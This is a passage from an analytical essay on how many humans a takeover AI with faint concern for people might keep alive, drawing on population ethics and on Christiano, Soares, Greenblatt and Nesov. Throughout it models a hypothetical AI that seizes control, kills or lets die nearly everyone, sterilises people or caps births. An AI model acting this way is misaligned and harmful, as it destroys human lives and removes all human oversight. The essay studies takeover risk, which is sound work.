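An AI that wanted to be nearly certain of humanity's survival would keep people in several separate colonies, because even a well-stocked one could fail. Suppose each colony has 10,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out over some period, independently of the others. The chance of losing every colony is then one in a million with two colonies and one in a trillion with four.

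Here the strength of the concern does affect the number of people, but only slightly. The second colony removes nearly all of a one-in-a-thousand risk, so it is worth about B/1,000 to the AI. The fourth is worth about a billionth of B, and a fifth would be worth about a trillionth. If a colony takes resources worth between a trillionth and a billionth of B, the AI stops at four. If it cared a million times more, it would stop at six, which would support 20,000 more people.

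Four colonies hold 40,000 people, whose bodies use about 4 megawatts at 100 watts each. Allowing 2,500 watts per person to include heating, air and industry brings the total to 100 megawatts. The AI with a billionth of the Sun's output to use for humans would have roughly a hundred billion times the 4 megawatts their bodies need, and it would have no reason to use the surplus.

Replacing a lost colony does more for safety than adding people. Each colony has only a 37 percent chance of lasting through a thousand such periods. If the AI never replaces any, the chance that all four are gone by the end is about 16 percent. If it refounds each lost colony with people from the survivors, humanity dies out only if all four fail in the same period, and the chance of that happening at any point in the thousand periods is about one in a billion.

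Fully independent colonies may be impossible, though, because all four would depend on the same AI. A mistake in its medicine or in its understanding of human needs could destroy them together. If the chance of such a shared failure is one in a million, colonies beyond the second or third barely reduce the total risk. The AI would reduce it more by making the colonies differ, or perhaps by leaving one entirely alone. Even an extremely cautious AI would probably not need billions of people. A hundred colonies of 40,000 would hold 4 million, or one person for every 2,000 alive today.

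### A humanity in storage

The minimum could also be zero. *On the Death of Species* (Finkelman 2018) describes three senses of "extinct" that the philosopher Julien Delord distinguished. A species is functionally extinct when it no longer contributes to the processes of its ecosystem, demographically extinct when it has no living members, and finally extinct when the information needed to propagate it has vanished. An AI that wanted only to avoid final extinction could keep a gene bank and no people. A human genome takes less than a gigabyte, so 10,000 would fit on a single large hard drive. Keeping the drive would use far less energy than supplying 4 megawatts for as long as the Sun lasts, so an AI with any use for the energy saved would keep the drive instead of a living population.

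Whether a gene bank satisfies an existence concern depends on the AI's exact preference. James assumes that a species does not exist in the relevant sense if all that remains is DNA in a test tube or a sequence on a computer. A reader who commented on *What is the value of a species?* worried that extinction is forever, and so considered tissue banks really important, along with records of what tissue cannot hold, such as life history and what animals learn from one another. For humans, those records would have to include languages and some account of how to raise a child. On this view, the ability to bring the species back is what matters, and an AI might keep that ability for a billion years without using it.

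Storing frozen eggs and sperm lowers the minimum population even for an AI that insists on living people. If the stored cells preserve the genetic variation, the living population only has to be large enough to survive accidents and raise the next generation. If the AI can raise the children, even fewer people are needed. Taken literally, "humans exist" is true as long as one person is alive, and the AI could grow a replacement from the stored cells before each one died. Nobody who values humanity for its own sake has this in mind, but a preference that an AI picked up in training might not rule it out.

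### From 8 billion to the minimum

A preference of this kind ranks final populations but leaves open how the AI gets from 8 billion people to 40,000. If the AI stopped all births outside a chosen group, everyone else would die of old age within about 120 years. If it let the population halve each generation, the decline would take 18 generations, or around 450 years. It could also kill everyone it did not need within days. Humanity would still exist after all three, so an AI with no other concern for people would compare them only by what it had to give up.

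The quick route is usually better on that comparison. If the AI could move 8 billion people to shelters in a month, as imagined earlier, it could move 40,000 in 13 seconds. It would then have no reason to delay its industry for the others. For all but one person in 200,000, the result would be the same as if the AI had no concern for humans.

Fear of accidents might slow the AI down. Until it has seen a generation of children grow up in its habitats, the billions of people on Earth are its best safeguard against human extinction. But at Ord's rate, delaying its whole expansion for 25 years would lose about five billionths of the reachable universe, too much for an AI willing to give up only one billionth. It might instead leave Earth alone for those years and expand elsewhere. The people on Earth would be safe during the test, but if the habitats worked, an existence concern would give the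 AI no further reason to spare them.

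## Concern for the people already alive and for what they want

An AI that wanted only for humanity to exist could let nearly everyone now living die and still get what it wanted. Christiano describes a different concern, which he calls kindness and defines as caring about whatever weaker agents happen to exist and about what those agents want. In his example, people care a little that actual cows get what the cows want. This differs from their tastes about how cows should look, which some cow-shaped object might suit better than a cow does. People will kill a cow to further another goal, but not for an arbitrarily small reason.

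Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping the weak. He suggests that a small share might arise if a mind is like an economy of many separate drives. Its kindness would then be the fraction of those drives that are kind, and the messier and more varied the drives, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

Kindness in this sense does not by itself give an AI a reason to create anyone. One commenter on the exchange between Christiano and Soares wrote that kindness applies to things because they already exist, and that filling part of the universe with new beings to be kind to would be something else. Christiano likewise regards impartiality between existing creatures and ones not yet created as typical of utilitarians and very rare in everybody else. The size of the human population therefore depends on what the AI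 thinks it owes the people already alive, including whether it should let them have children.

### A small utopia

Another reader told Christiano that even a trillionth of kindness seemed to imply a small utopia, where existing people live long and happy lives, perhaps better and longer than they would have without AI. There would certainly be enough resources for this, since a trillionth of the power in the reachable universe is about the Sun's output for every 80 people now alive.

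The reader meant this as a complaint. Christiano had put the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50 percent, and the reader feared that people would imagine utopia in the other half and worry too little. A third participant replied that utopia doesn't follow, because the AI might have other preferences about humans stronger than its kindness. Christiano agreed, and said that complete indifference isn't the main reason he expects deaths. His 50 percent also covers fighting during the takeover, AIs that care a bit but fail to coordinate, and AIs whose wishes for humans are incompatible with human survival. He also said that at a trillionth of kindness it matters whether stored brain scans count as survival, while at a billionth he doesn't think people need to die.

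Soares, who thinks this outcome is unlikely, described it as a "(small, limited, ultimately-childless) glorious transhumanist future". He did not explain why it would be childless. It might be childless, depending on whether the AI objects to killing people, wants them to be well, or wants them to have what they want.

### Not killing anyone

An AI that only objects to killing people gains nothing when someone is born. If it controls births, it will never have to support more people than were alive at the takeover, which would be about 8 billion today.

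In the invented example from the Redwood Research post, the AI loses 1 unit for each person it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it holds, and gains 10 for each star that humans use. The example gives no value for a birth, but the other values imply that a birth would be a loss for the AI. The baby would use resources that are worth a hundred times more to the AI when the AI holds them, and once the baby was born, killing it would lose the AI 1 unit.

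If everyone had as much sunlight as people on Earth have now, the Sun could support about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ people. A star is worth 1,000 units to the AI, so supporting one extra person would lose it less than a ten-quadrillionth of a unit, while killing that person would lose it a full unit. The AI would therefore always rather support an existing person than kill them. But a growing population could eventually fill a star. The AI could recover 1,000 units by taking the star back, but it would lose 1.8 × 10¹⁹ units by killing the people there, so it would never do this. It would have to give them a second star instead, and then more. The AI could avoid this without killing anyone by preventing the births, for example with a contraceptive in the water supply.

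A firm rule against killing makes the AI more likely to prevent births. An AI with only a weak objection to killing could let people multiply and kill the surplus later, whereas one that will never kill has to consider numbers in advance. Greenblatt's broad definition of death includes changing people without their informed consent in ways that they would find as bad as dying or that turn them into someone very different. Sterilisation would rarely count as death under this definition, and an AI could sterilise everyone without causing any deaths in this sense.

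Whether 8 billion is also a minimum depends on what the AI counts as killing. If it objects only to killing people itself, it can stop births, leave people to grow old, and have nobody left to support within about 120 years. That would count as extinction under Greenblatt's notes, because the takeover would have caused every human to be dead within 300 years. If failing to save people also counts as killing, the AI has to cure ageing, and the population stays close to 8 billion.

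The AI also loses its reason to prevent births if its rule protects only the people who were alive at the takeover. It could let them have children and refuse to support the children, who would have to live on whatever their parents shared.

### Keeping living people well

Concern for the welfare of living people requires more of the AI. Philosophers call the corresponding moral outlook a person-affecting view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) uses it to work out when people should want superintelligence to arrive. He contrasts the interests of existing people with an impersonal perspective, under which all possible future generations also matter. The paper is about human decisions, and Bostrom doesn't present the view as the whole of ethics. But the paper's lifespan figures show what would happen to a population that an AI cared for in this way and did not allow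 to have children.

Bostrom takes the average person alive today to have 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent a year, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. With a constant yearly risk m and no births, the number of people left after t years is

N = 8 billion × e^(−mt).

The table adds a case in which the AI also prevents all but one in a thousand of the deaths that remain.

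| Risk of death | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing continues | Almost nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 0.07% a year | 7.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 7 million |
| 0.00007% a year | 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion | 7.9 billion |

Curing ageing keeps the population nearly constant for a century or two, but over longer periods accidents kill almost everyone. At a death rate of 0.07 percent a year, half the people are dead after 990 years, and the expected number of survivors falls below one after about 33,000. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year life expectancy conservative, because superintelligence could also reduce infections, accidents and suicides, and because minds with backup copies might last vastly longer. An AI that wanted its 8 billion people to be well for millions of years would need something like those backups.

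An AI with this concern might also allow births if they were good for the people already alive. Children make many parents happy, and a world without children would distress even people who don't want to be parents. A critic of Bostrom's paper was confident that practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now living had a happy life. The AI would agree only to the extent that the infertility made living people unhappy. It would also have to weigh the benefits of births against any crowding they caused. Parents presumably gain less from a tenth child than from a first, so births would stop at some point, though the population could be well above 8 billion by then.

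Much depends on whether children born later count. "Whatever weak agents happen to exist" could mean the agents who exist at the takeover, or those who exist at any given moment. Under the first reading, the AI cares only about people alive at the takeover, and its concern ends when the last of them dies. Their descendants might number in the trillions by then and would have no more protection than if the AI had never cared. Under the second, the AI also cares about everyone born later. This protects later generations but also gives the AI a motive to limit their number, since every birth adds to what it has to provide.

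### Giving people what they want

Kindness, as Christiano describes it, includes respect for what people want as well as concern for how they fare. He points out that respecting someone's preferences in practice usually involves ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, and that decent helpers would try another way of helping if their help were unwelcome. An AI that sterilised people who wanted children would not be kind in this sense.

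Another commenter suggested that the simplest version of such respect is strict non-intervention. The AI would set aside some computing power for people and their surroundings, and let them run undisturbed. This assumes that people are software by then, but the AI could do the same with land and energy. Births would happen because parents wanted them, and the AI would have no preference about N. Some births would probably happen even if few people wanted big families. One participant in the exchange thought the wish not to die out as a species was so simple and deep that nearly any method of reading human desires would detect it. It is much less clear what satisfying people's other wishes would mean, but the desire for children is at least common and easy to recognise.

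Letting people decide doesn't necessarily lead to rapid growth. Suppose nobody dies, everyone has children at around 30, and all 8 billion people alive at the takeover take part.

| Children per couple | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Levels off at 16 billion |
| 2 | Grows by 8 billion every 30 years |
| 3 | Passes 3.8 quadrillion after about 900 years |

If people no longer aged and each couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the population would level off at 16 billion (8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on). If people still aged, the same birth rate would eventually reduce the population to zero. Two children per couple would keep a mortal population steady, but an immortal one would grow by the same amount each generation and take about 14 million years to reach 3.8 quadrillion. Growth is exponential only when couples have more than two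 children.

Averages can mislead here, though, because people want families of different sizes. If 99 percent of people had no children, and the other 1 percent formed a community that grew by 2 percent a year and passed on its taste for large families, those 80 million people would become 3.8 quadrillion in about 890 years. The population would take longer to reach that size if all 8 billion people grew in number by 1 percent a year. This is a worst case, because children don't reliably inherit their parents' views on family size. But over many centuries, a minority that does pass on its views can affect the size of the population more than the majority does.

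### Free reproduction on a fixed allotment

Even an AI with no opinion about how many people there should be has to decide how much people get. Growing at 1 percent a year, a population of 8 billion would reach 3.8 quadrillion in about 1,300 years, which is as many as a billionth of the Sun's output could keep alive at 100 watts each. If everyone wanted a share of a natural world like Earth's, the same amount of energy would support only about 80 years of growth.

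A larger budget doesn't postpone the limit by much. A population growing by 1 percent a year multiplies by a thousand in about 700 years, so an allotment a thousand times larger lasts only about 700 years longer. Giving people a fixed share of the AI's growing wealth doesn't help much either. The AI can't spread faster than light, so the volume of space it holds, and roughly the resources in it, can grow no faster than t³, where t is the time since it set out. A population that grew in proportion to t³ could keep growing for a very long time, but its yearly growth rate would be 3/t, which is 0.3 percent after 1,000 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000.

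Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a future of this kind is the most likely one. In a comment below the essay, Nesov puts the chance of extinction at perhaps 20 percent and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe at perhaps 2 percent. In most of the remaining cases, superintelligent AIs keep nearly everything and humanity lives well on a tiny allotment. Nesov compares the AIs' attitude to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer if they could prevent it safely and with trivial effort.

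Nesov expects life within the allotment to be good because advanced AIs would have no use for people. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being useful, and a superintelligence would gain nothing by treating humans the same way. If it keeps humanity at all, it might as well do so properly, since the machinery for running a good society would use only a fraction of the resources that the society itself uses. A commenter replied that this depends on a fragile balance, because people would eventually die out if the AIs valued humanity slightly less and would get a real share of power if they valued it slightly more. The objection is serious under a fixed exchange rate, but it seems too strong if the AIs divide their resources by fixed shares, because slightly weaker concern then means a slightly smaller allotment.

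But good management can't enlarge the allotment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so no one living on it could grow into a mind as powerful as the strongest AIs. People who wanted larger minds would use more each, and fewer of them would fit. Much later, after the stars have burned out, the stock itself begins to run down. Nesov expects this to limit how long individuals and civilisations of a given size can last, and eventually to force them to shrink or end. (By then, on Nesov's account, the "future of humanity" may include few biological humans or none.)

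With a finite stock of energy E, the number of people N, the power each one uses c, and the time T for which they live are tied together:

N × c × T ≤ E.

If a fixed supply of energy has to support twice as many people, it lasts half as long. Suppose people receive the same billionth of the Sun's output for the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left, and can store whatever they don't use. At today's average of 1,500 watts each, that energy would support 250 trillion people for 5 billion years, or 8 billion people for about 160 trillion years. Immortal people who cared about the distant future might therefore choose to have few children, without any pressure from the AI.

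A limit set by the resources allotted to humans is easy to confuse with a cap that the AI wants. If the allotment doubled, or if each person needed half as much, the resource limit would allow twice as many people. An AI that prevents births because it won't kill would still want 8 billion people or fewer even then. On the related question of freedom, Nesov argues that a superintelligence could set the conditions of human life without making people's decisions for them, just as humans obey the laws of physics in every detail and nobody thinks physics coerces them.

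Still, if people keep having children once the allotment can support no more, and the AI refuses to let anyone starve, it must either provide more resources or restrict births. Restricting births would turn a limit set by resources into one that the AI enforces.

Dividing the allotment among individuals would avoid some of this. A billionth of the Sun's output gives each of 8 billion people about 48 million watts, enough for some 30,000 people at today's average use. If parents had to provide for their children out of their own shares, the community growing by 2 percent a year would reach the limit of its shares after about 520 years and have to stop growing, while everyone else's shares stayed intact. A rule about property doesn't settle the harder question of whether the AI would then let that community's children go hungry.

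### Is this too specific to expect?

All of this assumes that the AI cares about existing people and their wishes. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that respect for the actual preferences of existing agents is a very narrow target among all the things a mind could want. The reader wrote that the alignment problem would be 90 percent solved if there were a decent chance of hitting that target.

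Greenblatt replied that humans give some weight to such preferences, however narrow the target, and that an AI is reasonably likely to give them a little weight too, even if developers make no serious effort beyond what is commercially expedient. Christiano had pointed out to Soares that humans became kind without any deliberate effort by evolution. Greenblatt also estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that an AI would be kind enough to want humans alive, leaving aside any trade.

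The reader answered that this generalises from one example, and asked whether alignment wouldn't then be fairly easy, since developers would only have to amplify the caring. That doesn't quite follow, because a preference that gets only a trillionth of an AI's resources might be too faint to find in training, let alone strengthen.

The worry about a single example is harder to dismiss, but Christiano has a partial answer. If humans noticed that they liked art and concluded that AIs would like it too, they would have picked the trait because humans have it. He argues that kindness is different, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, even if the species wasn't kind itself. Humans are still only one observation, but a less biased one than it first appears.

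Soares's view shifted slightly during the exchange. He came to think there might be at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He also found it easier to imagine an AI that granted people's wishes within a budget than one that did right by them in an intuitively reasonable way. The wish-granting AI could easily let people have as many children as they asked for and leave them to discover the budget's limit themselves.

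Human respect for others' wishes also has limits. A different commenter on Greenblatt's notes described a planet of aliens whose conventional morality says the best future is one where a machine they build turns everyone into paperclips, including the children. The aliens would object strongly to being stopped, but the commenter predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention anyway. An AI whose respect for people resembled human respect might likewise overrule people if it disapproved of what they planned for their children, or of their having children at all.

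The human example therefore supports some parts of kindness better than others. Many people who love their pets and would never kill a healthy one have them neutered. They want their pet to live a long and comfortable life, but they don't want to find homes for its young.

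## Concern that there be more humans

An AI that only objects to killing people, or only wants them to be well, has no reason in that concern to create anyone. Wanting more humans to exist would give it a reason, but "more humans" can mean at least four things. The AI might value the number of people, their total welfare, or continued growth in their number, or it might value the first million people more than the next million. The resulting population could be zero, quadrillions, or a few million that hardly ever changes.

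### Counting heads

Suppose the AI values each person at the same amount b, regardless of how many people exist or how they live. Under a fixed exchange rate, the AI uses all its resources to create people if b is larger than k, the value it gives up by supporting one more person. If b is smaller than k, as it is when the concern is weak, the AI keeps nobody.

Whether a seemingly weak concern that there be more humans has any effect depends on how little power a person can live on. Suppose an AI values having one star like the Sun for other uses as much as it values a trillion trillion people, so that its concern for humans seems weak. At 100 watts each, the Sun's output could support 3.8 trillion trillion people, so the AI would use every star to support people. At 1,500 watts each, a star would support only about a quarter of a trillion trillion, and the AI would support nobody. The switch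 comes at 380 watts per person, so this AI would support either an enormous number of people in meagre conditions or none at all.

With a fixed share, the AI has a set budget h and can keep N = h/c people, so it can increase N only by lowering c, the resources each person needs. Given a billionth of the Sun's output, an AI trying to maximize the number of people would choose 3.8 quadrillion people at 100 watts each over 18 billion on planets like Earth, then look for ways to support each person on less than 100 watts.

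In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky use farm animals to illustrate where this leads. Factory farm executives cared mainly about the number of eggs, and kept hens in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most. Farmers also replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and bred some meat chickens with breasts so heavy that the birds can't walk. Cattle farmers don't let their animals choose their own mates.

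Soares and Yudkowsky aim the comparison at people who hope that an AI with a taste for truth, beauty or symmetry would keep humans as a source of it. They reply that such an AI would find better sources, just as several startups hope to make beef without cows. An AI with a number concern couldn't replace humans this way, since humans are what it wants. But the rest of the comparison still applies, because a head count doesn't depend on how people live or which people they are. Among mammals, energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of body weight. If the AI bred people to half their present weight, each would need about 60 percent as much energy, so the same energy budget would support about two-thirds more people.

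Conditions for hens have improved in some places because some people care about the hens as well as the eggs. Likewise, an AI that wanted there to be more humans would have no reason to give each person more than the minimum unless it also cared how people live.

It also matters whether the AI counts the people alive at one time or everyone who ever lives. If it counts lives, a short life counts as much as a long one, so an AI that wanted the highest count from a fixed supply of power could get ten times as many lives by ending each at the age of ten instead of a hundred. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) cites Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10³² biological lives of a century each, or 10⁵² similar lives as simulations. A trillionth of the biological figure is 10²⁰ lives, more than 800 million times the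 120 billion or so people who have lived so far.

### Adding up welfare

An AI that cared about the total welfare of humans would have a reason to stop lowering c. The total is N × w, the number of people multiplied by their mean welfare. In an example from *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, 100 people with a welfare of 10 and 200 people with a welfare of 5 are equally good, because both total 1,000.

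Philosophers call the corresponding moral view totalism. Its best-known difficulty is the Repugnant Conclusion, named by Derek Parfit. Greaves states it in *Population axiology* as the claim that for any state of affairs, however good, there is a better one in which nobody has a life that is more than barely worth living. The second population only has to be large enough for its small amounts of welfare to add up to a larger total.

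An AI with a limited budget can't make the second population as large as it likes, so it has to find the best trade-off it can afford. Let c₀ be what a person uses in a life that is just worth living, and suppose that welfare is

w = ln(c/c₀).

Welfare is then zero at c₀ and negative below it, and every doubling of c adds the same amount. Since the budget h supports h/c people, total welfare is

(h/c) × ln(c/c₀).

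A larger c makes each person better off but allows fewer people. The slope of this expression is h(1 − ln(c/c₀))/c², which is zero when ln(c/c₀) = 1. The AI therefore gives each person e times c₀, or about 2.7 times the amount needed for a life barely worth living.

| Resources per person | Welfare of each person | Number of people, compared with the best case | Total welfare, compared with the best case |
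|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 0 | 2.7 times as many | 0% |
| 2 c₀ | 0.69 | 1.4 times as many | 94% |
| 2.7 c₀ | 1 | the same | 100% |
| 5 c₀ | 1.61 | about half | 87% |
| 10 c₀ | 2.30 | about a quarter | 63% |
| 100 c₀ | 4.61 | about one in 37 | 13% |

If a barely worthwhile life took 500 watts, the AI would allow each person about 1,360 watts. A billionth of the Sun's output would then support 280 trillion people.

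Other curves give answers similar to the logarithm's. Greaves, in *Optimum population size*, considers a family of curves that economists often use, in which extra consumption loses value faster than with a logarithm. Over the plausible range, the best allowance is between about 1.5 and 2.25 times c₀. Greaves calls the assumption of a fixed stock of resources unrealistic for an ordinary economy, where people produce most of what they consume. It fits people living on an AI's allotment better, because the AI wouldn't need their work.

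Greaves also distinguishes the Repugnant Conclusion, a claim about all imaginable populations, from a practical version about only the populations that can actually exist. Totalism implies the first but generally not the second. In the example above, the best population that the available resources can support has a welfare of 1 per person, well above zero. Still, each person gets only 2.7 times the resources of a life barely worth living, and most people would probably hope for more.

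How bleak this would be depends on where the AI sets the zero point for welfare. Some philosophers defend critical-level views, on which a new person adds value only to the extent that their welfare exceeds some positive level. If that level were w = 2 in the example, the AI would give each person 20 times c₀ and keep about a seventh as many people. An AI could also set zero far too low and count a life as worthwhile even though the person living it would rather not have had it.

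None of this protects the people alive at the takeover. A unit of welfare adds the same amount to the total whether it belongs to them or to newcomers, and some newcomers would get more welfare out of each watt. With fixed resources, no population scores higher on the total view than one made up of copies of the most efficient beings, which Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) calls the monoculture problem. The process would resemble the breeding of the modern chicken, except that the selection would be for happiness.

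The total number of people who ever live does not determine how many are alive at once, because they can be spread over time. Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, calculate how many generations should share a stock of resources when a generation that consumes exactly 1 unit adds nothing to total value. For a stock of 150 units that cannot grow, the best plan is to have about 55 generations that consume 2.7 units each, after which nothing is left and nobody else is born. If the stock can grow through investment and the setting is otherwise the same, the best plan has no last generation.

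An AI with a finite store of energy would face a similar choice. Concern for total welfare would determine how much energy it should use per person per year, and so how many person-years the store should support. The AI could still divide those person-years among a vast population for a few billion years or a small one for far longer. It would have to choose the vast population only if unused energy were lost.

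A fixed exchange rate gives the same all-or-nothing result as before. The best allowance yields a constant amount of welfare per unit of resources, and the AI compares that amount with what it could achieve for its other aims. If it could achieve more for those, it devotes no resources to total welfare.

### Wanting the number to rise

An AI might care about whether the human population is growing rather than how large it is. Such an AI couldn't sustain a constant percentage growth rate for long. At 1 percent a year, 8 billion people would become about 1.3 × 10⁵³ after 10,000 years, or roughly a thousand people for every atom in Earth. At 100 watts a person, they would need more power than the entire reachable universe could supply after about 8,000 years, and by then the AI could have reached only a small part of our galaxy.

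So the AI has to give something up. It could make the population grow more slowly. If the population rose from 8 billion to 3.8 quadrillion at a constant percentage rate over the 5 billion years the Sun has left, it would grow by only 21 people in the first year.

An AI could also prolong growth by starting from a smaller population. With a limit of 3.8 quadrillion people, growth of 1 percent a year can last about 1,300 years if it starts from 8 billion people and nearly 2,700 years if it starts from 10,000. An AI that wanted the longest possible run of growth at that rate would therefore have a reason to get rid of almost everybody at the outset. If it counted only the years in which the population grew, it could instead let the population double over 70 years, halve it in a single year, and start again. An AI that wanted the population to grow could therefore be more dangerous to the people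 already alive than one that was completely satisfied with their present number.

The AI couldn't rely on people to choose growth themselves, either. The population growth rate fell from 2 percent a year in 1965 to 1.2 percent by 2015, and the United Nations projection that Greaves uses puts it at 0.1 percent in 2100. Greaves calculates that if the rate had stayed at 2 percent, the population would reach 48 billion in 2100 and 350 billion in 2200. To get 1 percent growth, the AI would have to persuade people to have more children, or produce the children itself.

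A vaguer preference would be much easier to meet. If the AI only wants each generation to be larger than the last, one additional person per generation is enough. With a new generation every 25 years, this adds 40,000 people in a million years. Since larger populations use more of what the AI wants, it would start with the smallest group that could sustain itself and let it grow at this rate. For practical purposes, the population would be almost fixed.

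Growth can also result from caring about total welfare. Greaves reports 1969 results by the economist Partha Dasgupta on how a population should change over time to maximize total welfare, with later welfare given less weight. If doubling both people and equipment always doubles output, the best path has a constant growth rate, and the population can grow exponentially forever. If output less than doubles, because land or something else is scarce, the best path levels off at a constant population. Greaves considers endless growth completely unrealistic on a finite planet. An AI with galaxies to expand into has more room, but its territory still can't grow exponentially, so a population it managed this way would presumably level off too, or grow very slowly.

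### When the first people matter most

In *Value and population size*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (1983) proposed principles on which an additional person has more value when there are few people. He argued that in many cases these principles have more attractive consequences than maximising either the total or the average. Hurka begins by observing that Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas all seem to have valued the preservation of animal species (Grill, 2015). He then argues, as Sider (1991) summarises in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, that we make great efforts to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because there are few of them, and that perhaps the same goes for people.

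Philosophers have developed this into a family of variable-value theories. In the version Greaves describes, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by g(N), where g rises with the number of people, N, but more and more slowly, and never passes a ceiling. The value behaves much like total welfare for small populations, but for very large ones g is almost flat, so only the average makes much difference. The ceiling prevents the Repugnant Conclusion, because even an unlimited number of barely worthwhile lives can't be worth more than a certain small amount.

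To see what a preference like this does to human numbers, hold welfare constant and let only N vary. Let A be the strength of the AI's concern. If the value of N people is A ln N, each doubling of the population is worth the same, and the value of one more person is A/N. The AI adds people until A/N has fallen to k, so the best number is

N = A/k.

Now suppose there is a ceiling, so that the value is A(1 − e^(−N/q)). Here q is the scale on which the AI's interest fades. With q people it has 63 percent of all the value it could ever get from human numbers, and with 3q people it has 95 percent. The first person is worth about A/q, and the best number is

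N = q ln(A/(qk)).

If q is one million and the first person is worth 1,000 times what the AI gives up to support them, the AI keeps about 6.9 million people. That is less than one in a thousand of those now alive, even though this AI values there being more humans. It would accept a fixed loss as large as the upkeep of 990 million people to keep these 6.9 million, but it would not support any more people.

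The two curves respond very differently to a stronger concern. In this table, both start at 6.9 million.

| Strength of the concern | Best number with A ln N | Best number with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.9 million | 6.9 million |
| 10 times as strong | 69 million | 9.2 million |
| 1,000 times as strong | 6.9 billion | 13.8 million |
| 1 million times as strong | 6.9 trillion | 20.7 million |

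With a ceiling, greater wealth makes little difference either. Suppose the AI's other aims also have diminishing returns, so that k falls in proportion as the AI gets richer. Going from the output of one Sun to all the power in the reachable universe makes it about 10²⁰ times richer, and the best number rises from 6.9 million to 53 million. With A ln N, the population would grow 10²⁰-fold too. So both curves give a definite best number, but only the ceiling makes that number stay nearly the same as the AI's circumstances change. (The exception is when k is zero, because more people are then always at least slightly better.)

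Geometrism, a theory in Sider's paper, produces the same curve. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, divides the second's by a number r slightly above 1, the third's by r², and so on. If everyone has the same welfare w, the total cannot exceed w × r/(r − 1). With r = 1.000001, this limit is about a million times w, which matches a q of one million. Sider doesn't recommend the theory, partly because of what it implies about distribution. Greaves gives the example of Jim, whose welfare is 100, and Bob, whose welfare is 20. Under geometrism, moving 40 units from Jim to Bob, so that both have 60, makes things worse, because it takes welfare from the person who counts in full. An AI with this preference would keep a limited number of people and favour those already best off.

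*The Saturation View* suggests a different reason for additional people to count for less: their resemblance to people who already exist. On that theory, near-duplicate experiences add less and less value, with their total approaching a limit, while a new kind of experience adds nearly its full value. An AI that valued humans this way might want a great many if it saw each as distinctive, but might stop wanting more after a few thousand if it saw them as minor variations on one another.

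### Whom the AI has already counted

If people count for less the more there are, it matters who is included in the population. The philosopher James Hudson used this point against Hurka. His *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987) argues that theories like Hurka's inherit nearly all the faults of maximising the average, and that the Repugnant Conclusion is acceptable once people understand it properly. In Sider's version of one of Hudson's examples, someone creates a happy hermit who never meets anyone. On the theories Hudson attacks, whether this improves the world can depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Sider agrees that this is absurd.

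Absurdity is a reason for a philosopher to give up a theory, but it wouldn't stop an AI from having the preference. The AI with a q of one million keeps 6.9 million people if it counts only those who are alive. If it counts everyone who has ever lived, the 120 billion people so far have already brought the total value practically to its limit, so one more person is worth practically nothing to it and it keeps nobody.

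Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result about populations that a decision doesn't affect, such as past people, animals or distant aliens. If this background population is large enough, variable-value theories rank options almost as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the background's average welfare. Each new person then adds value according to how far their welfare is above that average, and the thousandth adds about as much as the first. An AI that included trillions of animals in its count could therefore lose the diminishing returns that would have given it a definite best number of humans. At a fixed exchange rate, it would again favor either as many humans as possible or none.

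### How fast interest fades

A q of one million was an arbitrary choice, and the result depends heavily on it. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, derive a value for q from a moral judgement that they expect their readers to share. They suppose that the future will be vast, with most people living much better than a happy professor in a rich country does today. Adding one such professor to that future, with no effect on anyone else, surely wouldn't make the world worse. But the professor would lower the average, so a variable-value theory can agree only if increasing the number of people still adds noticeable value when the population is already enormous.

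This makes the theories behave almost like totalism. Spears and Stefánsson compare 10 billion very well-off people with a larger population whose members each have 1 percent as much welfare. Totalism prefers the larger population once it exceeds 1 trillion. A calibrated theory of Hurka's type does so above 1.30 trillion, and a calibrated theory that gives more weight to the worse off does so above 1.13 trillion. Anyone who rejected totalism because of the Repugnant Conclusion therefore gains very little by switching to one of these theories. Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that capping how much any one person's welfare can contribute would avoid this problem, but many people would find a cap unattractive too.

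Their calibration of the Hurka-type theory corresponds to a q of at least 2.35 trillion in the ceiling formula above. If the first person is again worth 1,000 times what the AI gives up, the best number rises from 6.9 million to at least 16 trillion. The population would still be fixed, but at about 2,000 times its present size or more. With only a few billion people alive, such an AI would value each new person almost as much as the last, and would keep wanting more people for a very long time.

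This calibration is little evidence of which q an AI would have. It assumes that one more good human life can't make the world worse, and an AI has no particular reason to share that belief. An AI could consistently stop caring about adding people once there were a million, or a hundred. The calibration is informative only if the AI learned its concern from people and also picked up this belief from them.

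Even then, some human attitudes suggest the opposite. Someone who would do a great deal to protect the last hundred rhinos may see little value in adding a second million, but be offended by the idea that a good human life hardly matters because there are already billions. The first attitude implies a small q and the second a very large one. An AI trained on human writing could have absorbed either, but because it isn't human, it would view humanity from the outside, as people view rhinos.

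## Concern that the average person is well off

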